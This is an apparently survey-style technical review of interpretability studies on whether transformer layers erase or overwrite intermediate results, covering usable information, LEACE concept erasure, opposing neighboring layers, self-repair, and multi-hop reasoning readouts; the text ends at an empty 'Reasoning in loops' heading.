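The theorem assumes the numbers in a state have unlimited precision, but computers round them. A state in Llama 3.1 8B consists of 4,096 numbers, so in a 16-bit format it can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, or 17 bits per token, so there are more prompts of about 3,900 tokens than possible states, and some of those prompts must produce the same state. Nearly all prompts of that length are gibberish, though, so this doesn't show that any two texts a person might write would share a state. The argument also doesn't apply to the key-value cache, which grows with the prompt.

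Von Strauss worked out how much rounding is safe. If the two closest states in a set are a distance $m$ apart, they cannot meet as long as each moves by less than $m/2$. Rounding $d$ numbers to steps of size $\delta$ moves a state by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/2$, so no collision can occur if

$$\delta < \frac{m}{\sqrt{d}}$$

He tested Llama 3 and Qwen models on prompts from a collection of 100,000 texts. With 16 or 8 bits per number, no two prompts collided. With 4 bits, 1,713 pairs collided in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. He rounded each layer using a single scale set by its largest value, and finer scales might have prevented some of these collisions. A collision hides an intermediate result only if that result differed between the two prompts.

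Nikolaou and colleagues instead rounded the weights to 4 bits and found no collisions. SIPIT still recovered every ten-token prompt they tried. But this is a weaker test, because a network with rounded weights can still have finely graded activations.

The amount of computation needed is a more serious obstacle than rounding. An observer who has the states at every position can recover a 20-token prompt for Llama 3.1 8B in at most 2.6 million trials. If the observer has only the last state, the obvious method is to try whole prompts, and there are about $10^{102}$ of that length. Nikolaou and colleagues leave a faster method to future work. They also argue that missing information is not why probes fail. That may be true under the strict standard, but a monitor that has to read activations while the model runs cannot search through $10^{102}$ prompts.

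### Information that a given reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a reader. Let $V$ be the set of predictors the reader may use, such as all logistic probes. Each predictor assigns probabilities to the possible values of $Y$, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true value. $H_V(Y)$ is the lowest average loss that any predictor in $V$ can achieve without seeing $X$, and $H_V(Y|X)$ is the lowest it can achieve after seeing $X$. The usable information is the difference:

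$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y|X)$$

If $V$ contains every possible predictor, this quantity is the Shannon mutual information, and zero means that $Y$ has been strictly deleted from $X$. If $V$ is smaller, zero means that $Y$ has been deleted only with respect to the predictors in $V$.

Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the original, but a reader without enough computing power to break the code can use almost none of it. Decrypting the message creates usable information, whereas in Shannon's theory no processing can add information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies this idea to learned representations, which can hold a lot of information in a form so nonlinear that little of it is usable.

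The same thing could happen between the layers of a transformer. A linear probe might miss information at layer 20 that an MLP at layer 21 then converts into a simple direction. A probe's failure at one layer is therefore weak evidence about what later layers can use.

### A bit that a linear probe cannot read

Suppose a network has to store a bit $b$, such as whether a running total is above 20. Let $c$ be an unrelated bit, such as whether the prompt is in Spanish, with all four combinations of $b$ and $c$ equally common. The network stores $b$ indirectly by writing two numbers: $x_1 = b \text{ xor } c$, which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match, and $x_2 = c$.

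| $b$ | $c$ | Stored numbers $(x_1, x_2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | (0, 1) |

The stored numbers average (0.5, 0.5) whether $b$ is 0 or 1. A logistic probe computes a score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + k$, which is linear, so the average score is also the same for both values of $b$. The loss is a convex function of the score, so spreading the scores around their average can only increase the average loss. The probe therefore does best by ignoring the stored numbers and always giving a probability of 0.5, for a loss of exactly 1 bit. Guessing without the stored numbers also gives a loss of 1 bit, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0.

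A nonlinear reader can compute $|x_1 - x_2|$, which equals $b$ in every row, so its loss is zero and its usable information is the full 1 bit. Since $|x_1 - x_2| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, an MLP needs only two hidden neurons to recover the bit. The network can therefore keep using $b$ while a logistic probe extracts no usable information about it.

The zero refers to the loss, and other scores, such as accuracy, can differ. The linear rule "answer 1 if $x_1 - x_2$ is above 0.5" is right in three of the four cases, although training a logistic probe would not produce it.

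Now suppose the network keeps only $x_1$ at this position and stores $c$ somewhere else. A reader who sees only $x_1$ learns nothing about $b$, even with unlimited computing power, because $x_1$ is 1 half the time for either value of $b$. This is strict deletion from one position, but a reader who also finds $c$ can recover $b$. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same construction to show that a representation can be independent of a sensitive attribute and still reveal it to anyone who knows a second label.

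### What linear erasure guarantees

Researchers can also remove information from activations themselves. *LEACE* (2023) introduces a method called least-squares concept erasure, which prevents every linear predictor from doing better than a constant guess, for any convex loss. The paper proves that this holds exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. The argument about average scores in the xor example is one half of that proof. The method changes an activation $x$ to

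$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P W (x - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation. $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ keeps only the directions that correlate with the concept, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. For a yes-or-no concept, this removes at most one direction. Of all the linear edits that give the guarantee, it changes the activations least on average.

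LEACE changes nothing in the xor example. The averages are already equal, so there is no direction to remove, and $b$ can still be computed as $|x_1 - x_2|$.

He and colleagues used LEACE to erase attributes such as high cheekbones from four image models' representations of celebrity photos, then measured how well newly trained classifiers could detect them. They scored each classifier by how often it ranked a random photo with the attribute above a random photo without it, so a score of 0.5 is chance.

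| Classifier | Score |
|---|---|
| Linear, on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.5 |
| Linear, on new photos | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| Small neural network, on new photos | 0.863 to 0.903 |

The first score is 0.5 by construction, so it is not evidence of deletion. The second is slightly above chance because the guarantee covers only the data used for fitting.

In a medical test, He and colleagues erased the presence of a chest tube from representations of X-rays. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a classifier could still predict the tube with a score of 0.771, so the representations still contained information about it beyond the diagnosis. The overall scores don't show this. Patients with a collapsed lung often have such a tube, so the diagnosis alone predicts it with a score of 0.886, higher than the 0.804 that the best classifier scored after erasure.

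Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, point out the same weakness of linear erasure in language models, and add that earlier nonlinear methods leave it unclear whether a concept is gone or only harder to recover. Their method trains an encoder whose output should be independent of the concept but, together with the concept, sufficient to rebuild the original activation. If both conditions hold perfectly, the output contains everything in the activation except information about the concept. The proof assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the activation, and training only approximates the two conditions. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can block every nonlinear reader without damaging other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

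Linear erasure can also test whether a model uses the information being erased. In *LEACE*, the researchers removed linearly readable information about parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from every layer of LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69, so the model had been relying on the part-of-speech information. If erasing that information had not changed the loss, the result would have been ambiguous, because the model might have been using the information in a nonlinear form, which LEACE does not remove.

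In a smaller model, BERT, the researchers erased part-of-speech information from one layer at a time. Erasing it from layer 11 did the most damage, although linear probes detected parts of speech most accurately in earlier layers.

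## Components that subtract what earlier layers wrote

Researchers apply LEACE to a model from outside, but some transformers develop components during training that do something similar. These components read what an earlier component wrote and add its negative. Descriptions of transformers often ignore this. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026), for example, treats any signal a component adds to the residual stream as preserved for all later layers.

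### The memory-management conjecture

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues suggested that later layers might delete what earlier layers wrote, because space in the residual stream is limited. If each MLP has four neurons per stream dimension, the MLPs in the lower half of a 50-layer model have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The upper half has just as many neurons, all reading from the same stream. Components that removed information after it had been used would free some of this space, a role that Elhage and colleagues called "memory management".

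Elhage and colleagues found hints in the weights that some components delete information. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, so the neuron subtracts the direction it detects. Some attention heads attend mainly to the current token and reverse the sign of much of what they read there. But weights alone don't show how often a component deletes anything, and Elhage and colleagues warned that these neurons and heads might do so only under certain conditions.

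Whether a transformer needs to erase information depends on how many dimensions it has to spare. Yang and colleagues note that when theorists build transformers by hand and don't have to economize on dimensions, each layer typically writes only to entries that are still zero, so there is nothing to remove. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, design transformers that run the same block of layers several times. Values left over from one round would interfere with the next, so their networks reset each intermediate value to zero by adding its negative. In their seven-layer procedure for dividing small integers, the last layer only performs this reset. Normalization rescales values, which makes exact cancellation hard, so they store each number in a form that a component can still read exactly afterward. These constructions show when erasure would be useful, but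 not whether training produces it.

### An erasing circuit in a four-layer model

The clearest example comes from GELU-4L, a model with four layers and a stream of 512 dimensions, trained on 22 billion tokens of web text and Python code. Janiak and colleagues looked for outputs that stay in the stream while later components use them and that another component then erases. To follow a component's output $b$ through the layers, they defined the projection ratio

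$$PR(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

where $a$ is the stream at some later point. A ratio of 1 means that all of $b$ is still there, and 0 means that nothing remains along its direction.

In a made-up example, the stream holds two numbers, $(2, 1)$. A writing component added $b = (2, 0)$, and something else added the 1.

| Moment | Stream | Projection ratio |
|---|---|---|
| After the writer | (2, 1) | (2 × 2 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 1 |
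| After an eraser adds (−1.8, 0.1) | (0.2, 1.1) | (0.2 × 2 + 1.1 × 0) / 4 = 0.1 |

The eraser's own output has a ratio of −3.6 / 4 = −0.9, which is the difference between the two rows. Ratios always add up this way, so researchers can work out which components caused a drop. A new probe may still be able to read the remainder, so the final ratio of 0.1 doesn't mean that 90% of the information is gone.

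Janiak and colleagues computed this ratio for every component on 300 samples of the training text. One attention head in the first layer (layer 0) stood out because its output stayed almost fully present until the end of layer 1, and then the ratio fell to 0.12 during the attention step of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed 90.7% of the layer 0 head's output in the median case. In a quarter of cases they subtracted more than 1.12 times what that head had written, leaving a remainder with the opposite sign.

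The ratio would be just as low if the six heads always wrote (−1.8, 0.1), whatever the stream contained. To test whether they respond to the first head, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from the input that the six heads use to compute their values, while leaving it in the stream itself. With this change, 0.91 of the output remained after layer 2, compared with 0.12 normally, as expected if the six heads read that output and cancel it. They estimate that about 85% of the erasure in layer 2 depends on this direct path. The ratio still fell somewhat in later layers, so other components probably remove some of the output too.

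Erasure of this kind can distort the results of direct logit attribution, a common research method. The method multiplies a component's output by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens the component makes more likely, and it assumes that the output is still in the stream at the end. When Janiak and colleagues applied it to the two most likely next tokens at each position, the writing head's apparent contribution had a correlation of −0.70 with that of the erasing heads. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the writing head's apparent contribution.

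They also built prompts that exposed the error. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and direct logit attribution attributes part of this prediction to the writing head. The researchers then fed that head unrelated text while the rest of the model ran on the original prompt. The head's apparent contribution to "bottom" hardly changed across 300 random texts, so it can't have depended on the sentence about the cupboard. The contributions of other high-scoring heads changed a great deal under the same test.

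The cupboard result also makes it unclear what the six heads erase. If the first head favors "bottom" over "top" by the same amount whatever it reads, part of its output is a constant, and subtracting a constant removes no information about the prompt. Janiak and colleagues measured how much of a vector disappeared, but did not train probes to test whether any information about the text became harder to read. Their 2023 study is an early result about a single head in one small model, and they say it may not generalize. It does show that training can produce components that read an earlier output and cancel most of it.

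### Neighboring layers that oppose each other

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in much larger models. For each token, they measured the cosine similarity between everything one layer added to the stream and what each other layer added. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. If layers only build on each other, the values should be zero or positive.

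For adjacent layers, the cosine averaged around −0.2 over about 100,000 tokens, and some pairs reached −0.4. If two layers add vectors of equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second cancels a fifth of the first. That is far less than the 91% in GELU-4L, but it involves entire layers rather than one head. Such values are also very unlikely to arise by chance. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose stream has 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of −0.1 would be about six standard deviations below the mean for random, independent vectors.

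The pattern appeared in five of seven families of open models: Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show it. It was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. On average, layers further apart did not oppose each other in any family.

Saved copies of OLMo 7B from different stages of training show that the model learns this behavior. After 5% of training, there was no sign of it. After 21%, some neighboring layers in the middle of the network had begun to oppose each other. The effect then grew stronger and spread to more layers. The effect was present before any fine-tuning.

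Patrawala and colleagues found more opposition on tokens whose meaning depends on the surrounding text. In Llama 3.1 8B, a line break had on average 12.4 pairs of neighboring layers with a cosine below −0.1, compared with 7.6 for the token "sustainability". Numbers, dates and brackets also had many such pairs. The marker that opens every text, which has no context, had none. Each additional thousand tokens of context added about one opposing pair.

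Most of the subtracting seems to happen in the MLPs, whose outputs point against those of the preceding MLP and attention step. Attention outputs tend to point in similar directions to each other. In GELU-4L, by contrast, attention heads did the erasing, so the two studies have probably found different mechanisms.

A negative cosine could come from a third factor that affects both layers. To rule this out, Patrawala and colleagues multiplied one layer's contribution by a factor between 0 and 2 before the next layer read it. Doubling the contribution strengthened the next layer's opposition to it and reducing it weakened the opposition, in a nearly linear relationship. The next layer therefore responds directly to what the previous one wrote. When they removed the contribution entirely, the cosine became positive in many cases, which means the next layer supplied some of the missing content.

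They also asked whether the next layer weakens everything by the same fraction or picks out certain parts. For this they used the layer's Jacobian, a matrix that gives its response to a small change in its input. Suppose that some direction has an eigenvalue $\lambda$. If the input changes by $\Delta$ along that direction, the layer adds about $\lambda\Delta$, so the change in the stream becomes $(1 + \lambda)\Delta$:

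| Eigenvalue | What happens to a change of size 1 |
|---|---|
| −1 | The layer cancels it |
| 0 | It passes through unaltered |
| 0.5 | It grows to 1.5 |

For 50 cases in which neighboring layers opposed each other, the researchers took the 50 directions that contributed most to the earlier layer's output. The eigenvalues formed two clusters, near −1 and near 0.5. In 50 cases without opposition, the eigenvalues had a single peak at 0. So the opposing layer cancels some of what it receives almost completely and strengthens other parts.

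The eigenvalues are better evidence of lost information than the cosines. A direction carries information only if the activation along it varies between inputs, and an eigenvalue of −1 means the next layer removes that variation. But the 50 directions accounted for only a little over 15% of the earlier layer's output. An eigenvalue of −1 also describes only the original direction, so the layer could cancel a change there and write the same change along another direction.

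Patrawala and colleagues call their proposed explanation "propose and reject". One layer writes several candidate interpretations of a token, and the next uses more of the context to remove the wrong ones. At the last token of "1,808,202", a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer would keep only "million". They acknowledge that nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, much of what these layers erase is rejected guesses, and a monitor that reads a single layer could mistake one of these guesses for the model's conclusion.

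They think this could also explain why, in earlier research on sparse autoencoders, a language model judged more than half of the active features irrelevant or only vaguely related to the text. Some of those features might be guesses that the next layer was about to remove. But inaccurate feature labels would produce the same figure.

### Forgetting which token came in

A language model predicts the next token, so it may not need the exact identity of the current token once it has computed the meaning. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, measured how much information about that identity remains at each layer. They trained the same architecture on the same data for three tasks: predicting the next token, filling in masked tokens, and translation. They then sorted each layer's states into 10,000 clusters and checked how well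 a state's cluster predicted the input token.

In the next-token model, this information fell from layer to layer. In the translation model it fell much less, which makes sense because translation requires knowing the exact word. In the masked-token model it fell and then rose again in the top two layers. A token's state can't regain lost information on its own, so the recovered information must have come from other tokens through attention. However, these measurements rely on clusters, which are coarse and would easily miss a faint trace of the token.

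In larger models, the loss is sharpest at the ends of words and names. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify the current token and its neighbors. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy for both "Star" and "Wars" fell in the early layers, which did not happen at "Star". Accuracy also fell at the last token of ordinary words such as "northeastern", which Llama-2 splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern".

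Feucht and colleagues think the models are replacing the pieces with a representation of the whole. To test this, they searched 500 Wikipedia articles for sequences in which the probes' accuracy fell in this way between layers 1 and 9. In Llama-2-7b, 44.9% of the roughly 1,800 sequences found were words or names made up of several tokens. In Llama-3-8b the figure was only 5%, although that model has a vocabulary four times as large and may group longer phrases instead. The method also missed almost all of the multi-token words and names in the articles, so the drop in accuracy is at best a rough sign that a model has formed a unit.

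The researchers call this "token erasure", but their probes can't distinguish erasure from overwriting, and the researchers themselves write that the pieces "may be overwritten". The model might instead be moving the information into a different format. The probes were trained on a random sample of tokens, most of which do not end a name, so they could miss a format specific to the ends of names. Other prompts would still leave different states, so this is at most deletion for one class of readers.

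### When content moves instead of disappearing

In the other studies, too, information may have moved rather than been deleted. Suppose that a component writes (1, 0) and a later layer adds (−1, 1), so the stream becomes (0, 1). If the layer rotates every vector by 90 degrees in this way, no information is lost, because the rotation can be reversed. Yet the projection ratio falls from 1 to 0, as it would if the information had been erased. The patching test would not distinguish rotation from erasure either, because the −1 does depend on what the first component wrote.

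Turning of this kind seems to be common. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a twelve-layer model with the GPT-2 architecture and measured how much of each layer's output a fixed linear map could predict. In the median layer, such a map accounted for 74% of what the layer added to the stream, and a pure rotation, which preserves all lengths and angles, accounted for 63%. Most of what a typical layer writes therefore comes from transforming the stream in the same way for every input.

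Oskin also measured how much of a written direction survives to the end of the network. A vector added before the second layer keeps only about a tenth of its direction, while one added in the last third of the layers keeps up to eight tenths. The bottom two layers cause most of the loss, because they move the input token's representation away from the direction in which it entered. Between those layers and the top one, a vector in the stream largely stays in the coordinates in which a component wrote it.

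Low survival of a direction is therefore weak evidence that the content is gone. To show that the content is gone, a researcher would have to train a new probe after the change and find that it also fails. But rotation probably can't explain all of the opposition between neighboring layers. A layer that rotated the whole stream would also oppose what layers further back had written, and Patrawala and colleagues found opposition only between neighbors.

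### Copy suppression and self-repair

Lowering an output's score is different from removing an intermediate result. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes an attention head that reduces the probability of a token when earlier layers predict it and it has already appeared in the text. For example, after "Mary and John went to the shop, and Mary gave the bag to", such a head might reduce the score of "Mary". It does this by subtracting along a direction that earlier layers wrote to, which is the same arithmetic as erasure. But the name is still in the prompt and the key-value cache, and someone reading the middle layers could still see that the model had predicted it.

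McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found a broader tendency in late MLP layers to push down whichever token is currently the most likely. It is less clear how often such subtraction decides between two candidates. Oskin compared pairs of positions where the last four tokens matched but the model made different confident predictions, and found that the winning token received more support while the losing token was not especially pushed down.

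Self-repair occurs only after someone has damaged the network. McGrath and colleagues switched off one attention layer at a time and saw another layer make up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports the same for single attention heads, in several model families and on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but replacing its output with its output on unrelated text lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair amounts to 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes the score rose after the replacement.

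If a later layer normally erases part of what a component writes, removing that component can make the network look as if it repairs itself. Suppose an attention head writes $x$ and a later MLP normally subtracts $0.7x$, so that $0.3x$ reaches the output. When a researcher removes the head, the MLP has nothing to subtract, so the output loses only $0.3x$ instead of $x$. The network seems to have repaired 70% of the damage, although no component compensated for the loss. Rushing and Nanda call this mechanism "anti-erasure" and trace it to small sets of MLP neurons, which differ from prompt to prompt. Their finding is indirect evidence that MLPs in ordinary models erase part of what attention heads write.

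This explanation can't account for every case. When Patrawala and colleagues removed a layer's contribution, the cosine became positive. If the next layer had merely stopped subtracting, the cosine would have risen only to about zero.

Normalization also produces some apparent repair without any component responding. The last step before the unembedding divides the stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the divisor shrinks to $S'$ and all scores grow. Rushing and Nanda derive the change in the correct token's score:

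$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

where $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. With a score of 12, a head that contributed 0.5 and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02, the change is 0.02 × 12 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.27. A 2% change in length has offset almost half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair.

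All this makes it hard to judge a component's role by switching it off. In Oskin's model, removing the components that contributed most to a prediction lowered the prediction's score by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their contributions. Switching off a suspected eraser presents the same problem, because other components may erase the information instead.

### Results that a network has no need to remove

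Some networks seem to leave results in place after using them. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of numbers. In 17 of the 40 networks they examined for this question, sorting depended on both attention layers. In those 17, the first attention layer gathers information about which number comes next, and the first MLP processes it, after which the attention output is no longer needed.

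To check this, the researchers deleted that output from the stream as soon as the MLP had read it. Each of the 17 networks made the same prediction as before at least 98.5% of the time. After the MLP reads it, the output apparently neither helps nor hurts, so training put little pressure on the networks to develop a component that removes it. Gatmiry and colleagues did not compute projection ratios, so they can't rule out that a later component cancels some of it.

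The effect of removing the MLP's own output varied more between networks. When the researchers subtracted it just before the final readout, 12 of the 17 networks still made the same prediction at least 91% of the time, while the other five did so only 2% to 47% of the time. Networks that learned the same task can therefore differ in whether they still need this output at the readout, and a component that erased it would damage some of them.

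A small experiment on LessWrong, *toy transformers may represent belief state geometry*, directly tested whether a shortage of space leads to forgetting. It used small transformers trained on data in which information about a coin eventually stopped being useful for prediction. Narrowing the residual stream alone did not make the models drop this information, probably because attention could work out the coin's state again from earlier tokens, so dropping it from one position would have achieved little.

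### Why training might produce erasure

Elhage and colleagues suggested that erasing earlier output frees capacity, and this explanation fits GELU-4L best. The first head's output stays in the stream while layer 1 can use it and disappears soon afterwards, as expected if the erasure frees capacity. The model also has only 512 dimensions. But it is unclear how much of the erased output varied with the text, and erasing a constant vector would not free any room that another component needs.

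The capacity explanation is weaker for the opposition between neighboring layers. A network that used its space efficiently would let several layers use a result before removing it. Patrawala and colleagues point out that here the next layer removes the result, so only that layer can read it. Oskin's model also uses only about a quarter of its stream's width, and the same quarter at every depth. Larger models with more to store may be more crowded, but no study here shows that they run out of room.

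Error correction fits the larger models better. It would explain why the next layer cancels some directions and strengthens others, and why there is more opposition on tokens that depend on context. It does not by itself explain why GPT-2 and Phi work without it. Patrawala and colleagues suspect that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, may be responsible, but they did not train models with and without it. A direct test of propose and reject would have to identify the concepts that a layer cancels and check whether they are wrong for the text.

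The opposition could also be a by-product of how transformers work. Components read the stream only after it has been rescaled, so they can't detect its size. They might learn to write too much, so that their output still has an effect when the stream is large, with the next component removing some of the excess. Patrawala and colleagues looked at Gemma and OLMo, two model families that changed their normalization between versions. The newer versions should have had less of this problem, yet their layers opposed each other just as clearly. If the next layer were only correcting for overshooting, it should also weaken everything evenly, which it does not. Changing the architecture so that layers correct each other less could settle the question. If such models predicted text better, the correction would be a drawback of the current design rather than a benefit.

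On present evidence, error correction is the most plausible explanation for subtraction between neighboring layers, and memory management is a reasonable but unproven explanation for subtraction in GELU-4L. Neither requires pressure to hide information from an observer, since the models in these studies learned to subtract while training to predict text. None of the studies traced a known intermediate result, such as the 21 in the arithmetic prompt, from the layer that wrote it to a layer that removed it.

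## What remains of intermediate reasoning steps

Researchers have tracked known intermediate results through networks, but mostly to learn how models reason, not whether they erase information. In the earlier prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" is the intermediate answer that leads to 8. If the model erases "spider" after using it, the information should be detectable in some layers and then disappear from every place the model had stored it.

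### Where the intermediate answer appears

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, built 82,020 two-step queries from the database Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and ran them on six LLaMA and Pythia models. Because a model can sometimes guess the answer without the intermediate step, they dropped any query that a model still got right when they left out either "Imagine" or "the performer of". Further filtering left between 172 and 656 correctly answered queries per model.

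Biran and colleagues read the activations with Patchscopes, a method that uses the model itself to translate one of its vectors into words. The researcher takes a vector from the query and inserts it in place of "x" in a second prompt, which lists some names with short descriptions and ends in "x". If the model continues with "John Lennon", the vector held the intermediate answer in a form the model can use. The test was generous, because they tried inserting the vector at every layer, generated three continuations for each, and counted a single hit as success.

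The table gives the share of correctly answered queries in which the reading succeeded, and the average layer at which it first did.

| Model | Lennon, read at "Imagine" | Lennon, read at "is" | Yoko Ono, read at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32 layers) | 56%, layer 8.9 | 41%, layer 15.3 | 73%, layer 16.2 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80 layers) | 63%, layer 27.1 | 46%, layer 35.2 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
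| Pythia 6.9B (32 layers) | 75%, layer 5.4 | 75%, layer 11.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 |

The intermediate answer appears early at the token where the first step's wording ends, and often again later at the last token. To delete it, a model would have to clear at least two positions.

These averages show when the intermediate answer appears but not how long it remains. In LLaMA 2 13B, Biran and colleagues could also read the answer from late layers at the "Imagine" position, but almost only when they inserted the vector after the model's last layer on the second prompt, which amounts to unembedding it directly. The answer was therefore still there in a different format, though someone who had tried only the earlier insertion points would have concluded that it had faded.

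When a model knew both facts but got the combined question wrong, the intermediate answer tended to appear in later layers than when it got the question right. Biran and colleagues copied vectors from later layers back into earlier ones and let the model continue. In up to 66% of the failed cases, some choice of layers produced the right answer. This figure is an upper limit because they selected the best layers after seeing the results. Still, the experiment suggests that the intermediate answer often appears too late for the layers that could have used it.

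### Where the model uses it, and when it stops

Intermediate steps are easier to see in smaller models trained on invented facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-layer model trained on queries containing a starting entity and two relations. By layer 5, the logit lens showed the intermediate answer clearly at the first relation's token. After layer 5, the final answer began to emerge at the second relation's token. When the researchers replaced the layer-5 vector at the first relation's token with noise, the model no longer answered correctly. When they replaced it with a vector for the same entity taken from a different fact, the fully trained model usually still answered correctly. The model therefore uses attention at the second relation's token to retrieve the intermediate answer from the first relation's token.

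Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, found a different layout. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on questions like "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", with up to four steps. In the four-step model, they used linear probes to identify the right person out of 100 at each step. The probes could consistently identify all four people only at the last token of the prompt, and patching at earlier tokens had no effect.

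They then replaced the last token's stream at one layer with the stream from a question that differed in only one of the four people. Replacing the first person had the most effect in the first layer and very little in later layers. Replacing the second had an effect mainly in layers 2 and 3. So the model stops depending on each result soon after using it, which is disuse. A component could then subtract the result without harming the answer. Patching cannot show whether one does, because swapping one unused name for another has no effect whether or not a later layer removes it.

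Both of these models work through the steps in order, but large pretrained models don't always. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Patchscopes on questions with up to four steps that GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. On four-step questions, Llama 3's final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, earlier than the first intermediate answer, which became readable at the subject's token at layer 5.6. The reversal did not appear on two-step questions, and it grew with the number of steps.

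Liu and colleagues think the early layers recall many related facts at once and deeper attention layers pick out the relevant ones. If so, the model might never have needed an intermediate answer that is missing. Readings from very early layers are noisy, although this reversal remained after the researchers' filtering. Patchscopes also lets the model go on computing with the inserted vector, so some of what it reads out may be computed only after the insertion. The intermediate answers remained readable at the last token, where the subject of the question rarely was.

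### What the Jacobian lens shows

The Jacobian lens has given the most detailed view of intermediate steps in large commercial models. At layer $\ell$, Gurnee and colleagues translate the stream with the matrix

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the stream after the last layer at the same token or a later one. The average runs over both token positions as well as over prompts. Averaging over prompts removes what a direction happens to do in one context and leaves its general tendency to make the model say a certain word. Because the average includes later tokens, the lens can pick up a concept that the model isn't about to say but could say later.

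That makes it better suited to reading intermediate steps than a tool trained to predict the model's output. The tuned lens, which learns a separate translation for each layer to match the model's final prediction, tended to produce the final answer and miss the step before it.

Swapping intermediate answers, such as changing spider to ant, redirected Claude Sonnet 4.5 as often as Opus 4.5. It redirected the smaller Haiku 4.5 on 54% of two-step prompts. The direction for "spider" might contain a little of "8", so the swap could have changed the final answer directly. To check, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the intermediate answer with swaps of the final answer at different depths. Swaps of the intermediate answer took effect about 17% earlier, so the model seems to use the intermediate answer before it has the final one.

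The readings also change near the output. In Gurnee and colleagues' work, the lens shows concepts like "spider" or 21 between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth, then switches to the next word the model will produce. An observer who looked only at the last layers would find few intermediate steps, though they may still be present but rank below the next word.

The researchers tested how much of an intermediate answer the lens captures, using 90 two-step prompts. They built a separate representation of each intermediate answer by averaging activations over other prompts that implied it, then split this representation into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 10–15% of the representation's variance.

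| Part swapped | Answer switched |
|---|---|
| Lens directions only | 61% |
| Everything else | 28% |
| Everything else, with the lens directions held at their original values | 6% |

The model's further reasoning relies mostly on the small part of the representation. A component that subtracted only this part would stop the model from using "spider", but a probe could still find most of the representation.

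The lens can also miss information that the model is using. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to continue passages with a fixed line width. It broke its lines at about the right column, yet no number appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the line break. When they asked how many characters were in a line, numbers appeared at twenty positions in one passage, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model had the count in both cases, so an empty reading from the lens is poor evidence that a result is absent.

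Removing intermediate results too early would reduce a model's accuracy. Projecting out the ten strongest lens directions at every token across a wide band of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero. Accuracy on math problems fell much less if the model wrote out its steps, because the text then held the intermediate results.

### Reasoning in loops

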